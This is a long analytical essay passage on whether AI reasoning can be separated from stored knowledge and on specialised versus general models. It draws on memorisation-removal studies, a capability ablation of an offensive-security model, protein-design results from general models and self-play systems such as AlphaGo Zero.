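None of the four models was specially trained in reasoning, which can open a much wider gap. Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, was trained largely on synthetic text. It scored about 80% on MATH, compared with roughly 75% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is almost certainly much larger. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Phi-4 scored 3% and GPT-4o 39%. Phi-4's score may somewhat understate its knowledge, because Microsoft trained it to decline questions it would probably get wrong. Even so, a model can clearly be good at mathematics with little knowledge of trivia.

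### Taking knowledge out

Goedecke doubts that anyone can take this much further. People learn a technique from concrete examples, and can apply it generally only after practising it many times. He suggests those examples may be "load-bearing", so that a model would lose the technique if you removed them. For instance, a doctor who forgot every past patient might also forget how to weigh one symptom against another.

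He also objects that good reasoning may need broad concepts, which may not fit in a small network. He cites research at Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large model also had recognisable patterns for "animal" and "pet".

One way to test the first objection is to remove memorised material from a trained model and see what else breaks. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the research company Goodfire did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They used curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error rises when its parameters change slightly. Curvature is much higher for passages the model has memorised than for other text, which let the researchers find and suppress the parts of the network that mostly serve memorisation.

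The edited models got worse at recalling facts, as expected, but also at arithmetic. They could still answer factual questions when given the relevant text, and their logical reasoning held up. Models seem to do arithmetic partly from memory, as children do with multiplication tables. Goedecke may therefore be right about arithmetic but wrong about logic.

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports a cleaner split. Disabling the parts of a network that handled recall sharply reduced factual accuracy without affecting reasoning, and disabling the reasoning parts did the reverse. But the study used only 60 questions, and the reasoning half came largely from linguistics olympiads, where contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from sample sentences. Unlike most professional problems, these puzzles are designed to require very little outside knowledge.

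Switching off Engram in a trained model had a similar effect. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their previous level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93% of theirs. Cheng and colleagues concentrated on these two kinds of test because a model that suddenly loses a component it has learned to rely on may fail for other reasons, which makes the experiment a poor guide to mathematics or logic.

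Researchers have also kept the model the same and changed the subject matter. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs questions about real things with identically structured questions about invented ones. Models did significantly worse on the invented versions. *SynthWorlds* (2025) describes a similar test with two collections of linked documents, one about the real world and one about a fictional copy of it. Models were better at answering questions and navigating between pages in the real-world collection. Giving them the relevant documents narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

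These gaps could mean that knowledge of a subject helps a model reason about it, or that the model sometimes recalls a memorized answer instead of reasoning. The second explanation would support Karpathy's view, since removing memorized answers from a core would not reduce its ability to reason. Simple averages don't distinguish between the two explanations, and both are probably true to some extent.

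Reasoning also helps models recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) tested models whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched on and off, and found that switching it on improves answers even to simple factual questions. Meaningless filler text helped a little, presumably because it lets a model compute for longer, but most of the gain came from recalling related facts first. Reasoning hardly helped with the obscure facts in Li's probes, so it probably helps most with facts that a model half remembers. Reasoning and recall are therefore less independent than the idea of a core suggests.

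### Kimi without the hacking lessons

The Chinese company Moonshot AI provided a natural experiment in October 2026, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with far more computation spent on the later stages of training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to hack rose steadily during this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the training text and security tasks among the practice problems. It removed both when training the public version, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and compared the result with a version trained on everything.

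The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code it shouldn't. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, the public version 81%, and the older K3 33.3%.

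The later training added 57.2 points, and 47.7 of those, or 83%, remained without the security material. Most of the improvement apparently came from getting better at programming and problem-solving in general, which makes sense because attacking a program requires reading unfamiliar code and working out exactly what it does. Removing the security material still doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%.

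This is good evidence that some expertise follows from more general ability, but weak evidence for a cognitive core. Moonshot had already trained K3 on an enormous amount of text, and its cuts applied only to later training. The public version may therefore still contain a lot of security knowledge, which the extra training may have taught it to use. Ordinary programming text is also full of bugs and fixes, so no filter could remove everything relevant. K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, about 3,000 times as many as Karpathy's proposed core. Programming and hacking are also very closely related, so a similar experiment with, say, surgery and general medicine might turn out very differently.

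K3 itself had been much weaker at hacking than the best American models. When British and American government institutes tested it on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, it scored far below the leading models' average of 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. That is plausible if K3 learned partly from models that usually refuse to write attacks, because their outputs would have given it few examples to learn from.

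### Looking up a fact is not the same as judgement

A core with a good search engine could find any published fact and still lack an expert's judgement, because you can look something up only if you realise you need it. Suppose a patient takes two drugs that are safe separately but dangerous together. A pharmacist who knows about the combination will notice it on the prescription. A system that looks up only the usual dose of each drug will get correct answers but miss the danger.

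The system could check every pair of drugs, as good pharmacy software does, but this works only because someone already knew to check pairs. A field with 10,000 relevant facts has about 50 million pairs of facts, and a search can't identify which of them matter in a particular case. It ranks documents by how closely they resemble the question, while an expert often sees that something matters even though it doesn't resemble the question at all.

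Experts also recognise things they couldn't easily describe in a search. A chess database can find the past positions most similar to the one on the board. But if one pawn is on a different square, the old game may be an excellent guide or a misleading one, and a master can often tell which at a glance. Karpathy partly accepts this point. He told Patel that the core should have some basic knowledge, because if you have to look up everything, you "can't think in your head".

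A core could compensate by reading a lot before it starts work. Karpathy compares what a model has in its parameters to a hazy memory of something you read a year ago, and the text in its context window to working memory. Models answer questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in the context window. A core could therefore read a pharmacology textbook before seeing its first patient, and would finish it much faster than a student.

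But this kind of memory takes up a lot of room. Patel calculates that a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters stores about 0.07 bits in its parameters for each token of its training text, but 320 kilobytes for each token it is reading. A textbook of 100,000 tokens would take 32 gigabytes of working memory, although the text is only about half a megabyte. Newer designs need less, but a small core that reads a lot could still be a fairly large system while running.

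Reading also can't replace practice. A surgeon gains much of their judgement from seeing how thousands of decisions turned out. A core would have to do the same and store what it learned, so by the time it was as good as the surgeon, it would hold too much knowledge to count as a core.

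## Must expertise stay divided among specialised modules?

Surgeons seldom master chip design as well, because life is too short. Whether an AI that had learned surgery could go on to master other fields depends on why people specialise.

Human experts specialise partly because of what the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. Each generation of inventors inherits more knowledge than the last, so it takes longer to learn enough to add anything new. Inventors can study for longer, or learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest. In a 2009 paper on American patents, Jones found signs of both. The age at which inventors received their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. Teams grew by about 17% per decade, which would double their size every 44 years, and inventors became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between patents. In another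 study, Jones found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their famous work rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

Other trends could explain some of this. Modern experiments need expensive equipment and many people, and companies may have become more willing to name contributors on patents. But Jones also found larger teams and more specialised inventors in fields where each patent builds on a larger number of earlier ones, as you would expect if people specialise because there is too much to learn.

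In the 2015 book *Why Information Grows*, César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies economic growth, defines a personbyte as the most knowledge and know-how that one person can hold. A product that takes more than one personbyte to make needs a team, and a very complex one needs a network of firms. Hidalgo uses this to explain why a country can't start making jet engines just by getting the plans. It needs thousands of people whose skills fit together, and most of them can learn those skills only by working with people who already have them.

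### Short lives or conflicting knowledge?

Both accounts rest on the limits of a human life. A person learns slowly, works for about 40 years and can't copy their knowledge into anyone else's head. If it takes 10 years to reach the frontier of one field, mastering five would take 50 and leave no time for work. Software avoids most of these limits. Developers can spread one model's training over thousands of chips, each working through different text, and combine the results. They can then run as many copies of the finished model as their hardware allows. Storage capacity isn't a serious obstacle either, if a model with a trillion parameters can hold what more than 1,000 experts learn from practice.

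But bodies of knowledge might also interfere with each other, in which case even an immortal learner would do better to keep them apart. This happens in neural networks. If you train a network on chemistry and then only on law, the changes that improve its law tend to damage its chemistry, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Mixing the two kinds of text largely prevents this, but the subjects still compete for the network's limited capacity. In 2020, Facebook researchers trained language models of the same size on different numbers of languages. Average accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. Making the model larger recovered some of the loss.

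That looks more like a shortage of model capacity than a conflict between languages. A 2023 study at Meta found something similar for speech and text: training on both hurt performance in small models but improved it in a model with 30 billion parameters. Some conflicts have nothing to do with model size. "Consideration" has a special meaning in contract law, and British and American engineers follow different building codes. But a single system can learn which meaning or code applies, much as a bilingual person keeps two languages apart. It is hard to think of expertise in one field that would make someone worse at another even when they knew which field they were in.

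So the human division of labour is weak evidence that AI must divide its knowledge too. Specialised modules, which are competent in one field and of little use outside it, may still be worth building because they might be cheaper or easier for their owners to improve.

### The case for modules

Drexler made the best-known case for a modular future in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler pointed out that companies develop AI to do particular jobs, such as translation, and expected them to go on doing so, whereas many people then imagined superintelligence as a single agent with its own goals. Each system provides a service, meaning it performs a bounded task with limited resources and then stops. A comprehensive set of services would include developing new ones, so together they could do anything a general intelligence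 could by building a system for any job that came up. AI would still speed up AI research, but no single agent would have to rewrite itself.

*Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) updates this view. Drexler admits to having had no idea in 2019 how strong and general language models might become, and now would use them to coordinate everything else, so that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". Drexler describes knowledge as a compact core of general principles surrounded by specialised fields, each with its own core and surrounding specialities. This is close to the ensemble hypothesis about general intelligence, except that the narrow problem-solvers are separate programs that different people can build.

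The essay's most concrete argument is about the cost of training. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, N, times the amount of text, D. Developers who want the best model for their money increase D in proportion to N, so the computation grows as N². A model a tenth the size therefore needs a hundredth of the computation. The table shows what the same budget could buy. Its last column uses a common rule of thumb from 2022 of about 20 tokens of text per parameter.

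| Number of models | Parameters in each | Total parameters | Total text needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 billion | 0.5 trillion | 10 trillion tokens |
| 100 | 50 billion | 5 trillion | 100 trillion tokens |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 50 trillion | 1,000 trillion tokens |

Ten thousand small models have 100 times as much room for knowledge as one large one, and each is far cheaper to run. But nobody has 1,000 trillion tokens of good, distinct text to divide among them (see the last column). Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The specialists would mostly have to be trained on the same text. Some repetition is useful, since a model needs many exposures to store a fact. Every specialist also needs English, arithmetic and common sense, so much of the extra room would be taken up by 10,000 copies of the basics.

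Drexler blames the slow spread of specialised models on a lack of people who understand both the specialty and machine learning, rather than on the cost of computation. Cardiologists, for example, work in hospitals and rarely know how to train a neural network, while AI developers have concentrated on skills they can judge for themselves, especially programming. Drexler expects AI assistants to remove this barrier by guiding cardiologists through collecting data and designing tests. He also argues that dividing expertise among modules would speed AI up, because developers could update one module without retraining the rest, which might cut the time between improvements from months to days.

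Belova, Kansal and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) make a different argument for specialists in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*. They propose "societies" of small models, each superhuman in one field. They argue that language models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, because those fields already have precise abstractions. For other fields, they would first build the abstractions, for instance as a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them. A medical graph might record that drug A blocks enzyme B and that enzyme B breaks down drug C. A program can follow those two links and write an exercise whose answer is that A raises the level of C in the blood. A small model would train on thousands of such exercises. A more broadly trained model would split up users' questions and send each part to the right specialist.

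A knowledge graph is a lot like Lenat's Cyc, and someone still has to build it, but the graph is only teaching material, so the model can learn to fill gaps that would have stopped Cyc. In 2025 the Princeton group built about 24,000 exercises from a medical knowledge graph and used them to train a model with 32 billion parameters, which then beat leading reasoning models on a set of medical questions the group had written. But the group started with a general model that could already reason well, so the result supports adding specialised training to a general model more than it supports doing without one.

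Splitting up the questions may also be difficult, because the model at the front needs some of the specialist's knowledge to identify that a question about a rash is partly about a drug.

### General models keep catching up

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter language model, BloombergGPT, from scratch. About half of its training text was financial. On financial tasks it beat general models of similar size and even one with 176 billion parameters. Within months, though, other researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, did much better on several of the same tasks. On one test about company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76% of the questions correctly and BloombergGPT about 43%.

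This became a popular warning against specialised models, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of breadth from that of size. GPT-4 was almost certainly much larger and trained with far more computation. Comparison with models closer to BloombergGPT's size suggests that training on financial text did help it. A company that can afford only a small model may be right to specialise it, but may still lose to a rival that spends a hundred times as much on a general one.

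Mathematics followed a similar course. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two systems built for mathematics, together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google reached gold, writing their proofs in ordinary English. Belova and colleagues cite an earlier version of AlphaGeometry as evidence that specialists can beat generalists on hard problems. It was evidence of that in 2024, but its lead over general models didn't last long.

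The evidence from biology is more mixed. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. According to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*, it scored 0.751 on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, and beat the general GPT-5.4 on six of the eleven tasks in a test of skills such as planning experiments. GPT-5.4 scored 0.732 on BixBench, so special training added about two percentage points there and gave no clear advantage on the other five tasks in the second test. OpenAI still thinks a separate model is worthwhile, and in September it opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide, as its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* (2026) announced. One reason for keeping the model separate may be that a company can restrict who uses a biology model without restricting its main product.

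Specialised models increasingly start out as general ones. The essay *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* predicted this a few years ago. Its writer had long expected many small specialised models to win, but decided that most real work needs common sense that only a large model has. The writer therefore expected people to customise large models, and thought small ones would survive in very narrow jobs, where they would work more like ordinary software libraries. GPT-4b micro, the protein model in OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, fits the prediction. OpenAI made it by further training a scaled-down version of its general model GPT-4o, mostly on proteins.

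Customising a model can take very little storage. A popular method leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and adds a small correction to each of its large tables of numbers. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. The correction is the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, which together have 131,072 entries, or 1/128 as many. Hobbyists who make pictures with AI share thousands of these corrections and often add several together, which mostly works. But a correction is useless without the model it was made for. Its small size shows how little a general model has to change to specialise, but doesn't show that all of a specialist's competence would fit in so small a file.

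### Can a general model design proteins?

Protein design is a hard test for general models because the specialised tools are very good. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and what it does depends largely on that shape. To design a small protein that binds to a chosen target, such as a protein on the surface of a cancer cell, researchers usually use three specialised models. The first generates a shape that fits the target, the second finds a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape, and the third predicts whether the result will fold and bind as intended. A laboratory then makes and tests the best candidates.

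In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that a general model could do some of this through reasoning and code. GPT-6.2 proposed shapes for small proteins to bind five human targets. In one case, it suggested how the small protein and its target might fit together, then wrote and ran code to look for shapes and amino acids that would allow this. OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound their targets.

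GPT-6.2 did only part of the work. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) explains that one specialised model, SolubleMPNN, chose the amino acids, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, selected the candidates to test. The 10.9% is therefore a score for the combination. Measuring GPT-6.2's contribution would require putting shapes from another source through the same later steps and comparing how many bound.

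The hits were also spread very unevenly across targets, with 18 for IL-17A and only one for TrkA. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the overall hit rate with the 19% in the original 2023 paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. Three of RFdiffusion's five targets were also among OpenAI's, and those three produced only nine of GPT-6.2's hits. If OpenAI tested about the same number of designs for each target, under 5% of its designs for those three worked.

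Newer specialists perform better still. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* reports hit rates of up to 63.5% from a campaign with 133 targets, though laboratories count hits differently. RFdiffusion has had two successors, and the Institute for Protein Design's *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025) describes the second as ten times faster than the first. This single model designs enzymes and proteins that bind DNA, small molecules or other proteins, and in computer tests it matched or beat earlier tools across these tasks. So the specialists are becoming more general, at least within biochemistry.

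GPT-6.2 did much better when it started from antibodies that already worked. OpenAI asked it to rewrite parts of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound their target. In a similar test with pieces of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 new versions still bound their targets. OpenAI also ran tests on computers, and the results varied widely between tasks.

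| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how a small molecule fits a protein (PoseBusters) | GPT-6.2: 93% | DiffDock-L: 50% |
| Build a protein around a required feature (MotifBench) | Unreleased model: 43.7% | RFdiffusion: 27.8% |
| Predict a protein's shape from its sequence (average score from 0 to 1) | Best unreleased model: 0.38 | ESMFold2: 0.93 |

The first two rows slightly overstate how well the general models compare with specialists. DiffDock-L is not the strongest specialist for its task, since Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 scored about 76% on a version of the same test in 2024. On MotifBench, GPT-6.2 itself did slightly worse than the original RFdiffusion. Faisal adds that OpenAI thinks some of its scores may partly reflect memorisation, because the structures in the tests were public.

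The score of 0.38 in the last row is a failure, because researchers usually treat two proteins as having the same overall shape only if they score above 0.5. Yet the same family of models can design proteins that fold and bind. A plausible explanation is that design can be limited to simple shapes that the model handles well, whereas prediction has to work for any sequence that evolution has produced. Specialised predictors learned to do that from hundreds of thousands of structures that laboratories had determined over decades. General reasoning apparently hasn't replaced that detailed knowledge, though it may have replaced some of the skill of choosing what to build.

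### A protocol twelve kilobytes long

Anthropic had tried a different division of labour three months earlier. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes campaigns in which the company's general models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, used specialised tools to draw the protein shapes. Each model received the names of its targets, a cloud computing budget and a written protocol. It then read about the targets, chose which part of each to bind, installed and ran the design software, and submitted 30 ranked designs per target, with no human involvement in the design decisions.

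Two outside laboratories tested the designs. Of the 1,320 with usable measurements, 354 (27%) bound their targets, and at least one of Claude's designs bound for 14 of the 15 targets. On the target RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in a recent open competition. Claude's 27% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 10.9% because the targets and methods differ. But Claude's results suggest that a general model can achieve more in protein design by running specialised tools well than by replacing them.

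The protocol was an attempt to write down the working knowledge of an expert designer in about 16,000 words. At six characters per word (counting spaces) and about 1 bit per character, that is 96,000 bits, or 12 kilobytes. Only a third of it was about science and tools. The rest covered tasks such as pacing the budget, supervising sub-agents and checking results, and Anthropic revised those parts over several trial campaigns until Claude could work reliably for a day or two. So the expertise one person needs to coordinate a campaign seems to compress very well. But the protocol came with a library of papers, and most of the detailed knowledge of proteins was in the parameters of the specialised models.

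In the same study, Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time and 26.7% when it handled 14 at once. The difference may come more from the extra money than from the narrower focus, because the model could spend $10,000 per target when it worked on one at a time, but only about $3,600 per target when it had $50,000 for all 14. Even if focus did help, the same general model did the work both times.

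### What the "experts" in a mixture of experts do

Many of the largest language models are already divided internally. They are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their blocks, called experts, for each token. Despite the name, these blocks seldom specialise in fields such as medicine, law or engineering.

At each layer of the network, the current token is a list of numbers, x. A small component called a router multiplies x by a table of learned weights to get one score for each expert, keeps the few highest scores and turns them into proportions gᵢ that add up to 1. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts produce:

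y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Mixtral, a model the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and uses two per layer for each token. Each layer has 28 possible pairs, so a token could take any of 28³² routes through the network. The router selects experts separately for every token, so neighbouring words in a medical article can go to entirely different experts.

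Mistral's researchers found almost the same pattern of expert use across biomedical abstracts, philosophy papers and a collection of papers mostly from physics, mathematics and computer science. The experts seemed to respond more to the form of the text than to its subject. For example, the spaces that indent code often went to the same experts.

This is partly because developers usually penalise the router for using some experts much more than others, since an idle expert wastes hardware. With two of eight experts active, each should handle about a quarter of all tokens. If medicine makes up 2% of the text, an expert that dealt only with medicine would sit idle 98% of the time. Even in a medical article, most words are ordinary ones like "the" and "after", which require no medical knowledge. Later models with many more, smaller experts specialise somewhat more by subject. For example, OLMoE,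 an open model from 2024, has some experts that respond mainly to scientific papers or computer code.

Developers can also deliberately build experts around subjects or data owners. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI introduced FlexOlmo, in which each owner of private data trains an expert on its own machines, starting from a shared public model. The Institute can then join the experts into one network without seeing the data, and an owner can later withdraw its expert. Adding these experts raised the public model's average score by a relative 41% or so. Developers can therefore keep human fields in separate modules if they choose, but ordinary training does little to encourage this separation.

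### One agent or many parts?

Claude with a set of protein tools looks like one agent, because a single model sets the plan and decides which results to trust. It also looks like a collection of modules, because ten programs produced the protein shapes and others chose the sequences. Biomni, a biomedical agent from Stanford University that Drexler discusses, is a larger example, with one language model running 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Calling such a system one expert or several modules doesn't change what it can do.

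Who owns the parts matters more. Shanehsazzadeh notes that every specialised model Claude used was open source, so any laboratory can download the same tools. Anthropic left out AlphaFold 3's trained parameters and two other well-known tools because of their licences. Competitors can't download Claude itself. Rivals could catch up in days if the lead in protein design came from the tools, but if it comes from Claude, Anthropic can decide whether to share it.

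Modularity supports Hanson's picture of widely shared progress only if different people own the modules and have to trade with one another. A project that can copy and run 10,000 specialised models has much the same advantage as a project with one enormous model. Conversely, a single general model gives nobody a lead if anyone can download it. Drexler warns that a coordinating model with few skills could still direct enormous AI resources, so whoever controls the best coordinator might gain a great deal from other people's modules.

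Some parts can't be copied at all. Claude's protein design campaigns took a day or two of computing, but Anthropic still had to send the designs to Adaptyv Bio in Switzerland and Twist Bioscience in California, where staff and machines made the proteins and measured which ones bound.

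## Can AI acquire missing expertise quickly?

How quickly an AI can acquire expertise depends largely on whether it needs computation or experiments. The laboratory results for Claude's 1,320 protein designs, with a yes or no for each, would fit in 165 bytes, but nobody could have known them before the laboratories had made and tested the proteins. Naming the best move in a game of Go takes only 9 bits, since the board has 361 points, and a player could find it with enough computing time and no experiments.

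In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure of the cost in computation. The logical depth of a string x is roughly the running time of the fastest program that prints it, counting only programs that are nearly as short as possible:

depth(x) = least running time of any program p that prints x, where length(p) ≤ K(x) + s

K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, and s is a small allowance of extra bits. Without the allowance, a program one bit longer than the shortest would be excluded even if it ran a million times faster.

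The list of random telephone numbers is shallow because its shortest description is roughly the list itself, and printing it takes little computation. Bennett gave a deeper example, a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner from calculating the rest. A complete guide to perfect play at Go would be far deeper, as far as anyone knows.

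Bennett also showed that a fast, simple process can't turn something shallow into something deep, except by great luck. An AI that lacks a deep piece of knowledge therefore has to do a long computation or copy the answer from someone who has already done it. But experts need only good answers rather than perfect ones, and good answers can take much less computation to find.

### Three days of Go

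AlphaGo Zero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go from little more than the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it improved through self-play, or playing against itself:

1. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for every possible move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. Its parameters start out random, so at first both are worthless.
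2. A search program uses the network to look ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations before each move, favouring moves that the network likes, that have led to good positions, or that it has seldom tried. The share of simulations each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually much better than p.
3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, choosing moves according to π. The rules then give the result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
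4. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the loop begins again.

The training minimises this total:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the possible moves a, and the last term discourages needlessly large parameters, θ. The middle term is the same penalty that developers use in distillation. Here the teacher is the program's own search, so the network learns to predict, without searching, which moves the search would favour.

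AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to overtake the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professional Go players use, then came to prefer variations nobody had known. It learned in a different order from people, learning ladders, a pattern of capture that beginners pick up early, only late in its training. Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to imitate human experts. The imitation network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

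AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person playing three games a day would need about 4,500 years to play that many. At 150 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, the program's thinking time adds up to more than nine years, so over 1,000 games must have been running at once during training. The finished program needed only four specialised chips to play. Learning was fast because DeepMind could run many games in parallel, and because each game had a certain result that took almost no effort to determine.

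### What did Yudkowsky and Hanson make of it?

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. The program discarded the Go tactics that people had developed over centuries and taught to children from an early age, and it played better without them. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, the need for such accumulated knowledge, and for specialised parts bought from many companies, was supposed to stop any single AI from racing ahead. Yet one laboratory had built this stronger player with a simpler program than before. In two years, Go programs had gone from posing no real threat to professionals to far surpassing them, without any AI redesigning itself.

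Hanson replied that he had been asking a much broader question, whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the economy. Computer science already had simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He praised AlphaGo Zero as another such tool but doubted it was anywhere near the last one needed. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and he thought the details of the combination usually matter more than any single tool.

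A commenter fairly objected that AlphaGo Zero had replaced just such a combination. Earlier Go programs relied on hand-made descriptions of the board and several separate parts, and AlphaGo Zero did better without them. But that simplification covered only one game. DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The program, AlphaZero, used the same learning method for each game but had to start each one from random settings, without anything it had learned from the others.

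Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system, in which a player can learn everything by playing. He suggested that Hanson's side might now fall back on "empirical bits", facts about the world that are slow to learn however fast an AI thinks. He doubted this argument too, because people need centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days, even with all the facts they need. But human slowness at Go shows only that people compute slowly, so we can't infer from it how long it takes to find out whether a drug works.

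### StarCraft II and Dota 2

Two video games were a harder test, because players see only part of the map and take thousands of actions before anyone wins. The frequent claim that AI needed human data to master both games is largely right for StarCraft II, in which players build armies and fight. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained their program AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by fairly strong players (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of playing against other versions of itself, it was better than 99.8%.

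In a smaller experiment in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a version trained without any human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method and 418 for the weakest opponent built into the game. The paper explains that a player can choose from up to 10²⁶ actions at each step, so a program that tries things at random has almost no chance of finding a good strategy. For example, a program that fights well with ground troops will do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. It will then tend to give up on aircraft before discovering what they are good for, unless it has learned to use them by imitating people.

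But the claim is wrong about Dota 2, a game for two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five was trained by self-play, with 80% of games against its current version and 20% against older ones. The system beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

OpenAI Five still had plenty of human help. Team members who knew the game wrote a system of rewards for things like collecting resources, and these rewards turned out to be important for training. The program bought items according to hand-written rules and could play only 17 of the 117 characters. A list of rewards is far shorter than 971,000 recorded games, so well-chosen advice can apparently replace a much larger amount of recorded practice.

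Finding out what to build also took a lot of time and computation. Berner and colleagues spent ten months training OpenAI Five while they changed the program and the game's makers changed the game. A second version, trained from scratch with the final design, took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and it beat the original in more than 98% of games. Someone who had copied the final design would have avoided most of the training time and computation.

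Better methods may reduce the need for human help. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) rewarded their program only for winning and gave it no human games. It became superhuman in seven days on four chips, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Like StarCraft II, Generals.io is a real-time strategy game with a hidden map, but it is much simpler, so this result doesn't show that the same method would work for StarCraft II. All of these programs could also practise in many copies of the actual game at once, while surgeons and generals have no comparable way to practise.

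### The knowledge production loop

In 2025 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt described a more general version of what AlphaGo did, which he calls the knowledge production loop. He distinguishes crystallised intelligence, which is how well a system does with very little thinking, from fluid intelligence, which is how much it improves by thinking at length. Good stored knowledge makes long thinking more productive, and long thinking produces new knowledge to store. AlphaGo Zero was rated both with and without search, which separates the two kinds of intelligence. Its network alone was rated 3,055, about as strong as the program that beat the European champion in 2015. With search it was rated 5,185. On this scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins 75% of games.

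The loop can produce superhuman ability even if the method of thinking never changes. Cotton-Barratt adds a second loop, in which a system also improves its own thinking methods, and expects this to make progress more explosive. Each improvement might take many turns of the first loop. In early 2025 he judged that language models had not quite closed even the first loop, because they lacked clear feedback and had too many possibilities to explore.

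AI systems soon got clear feedback in mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Lean played a major role in OpenAI's work and in that of two rival mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge.

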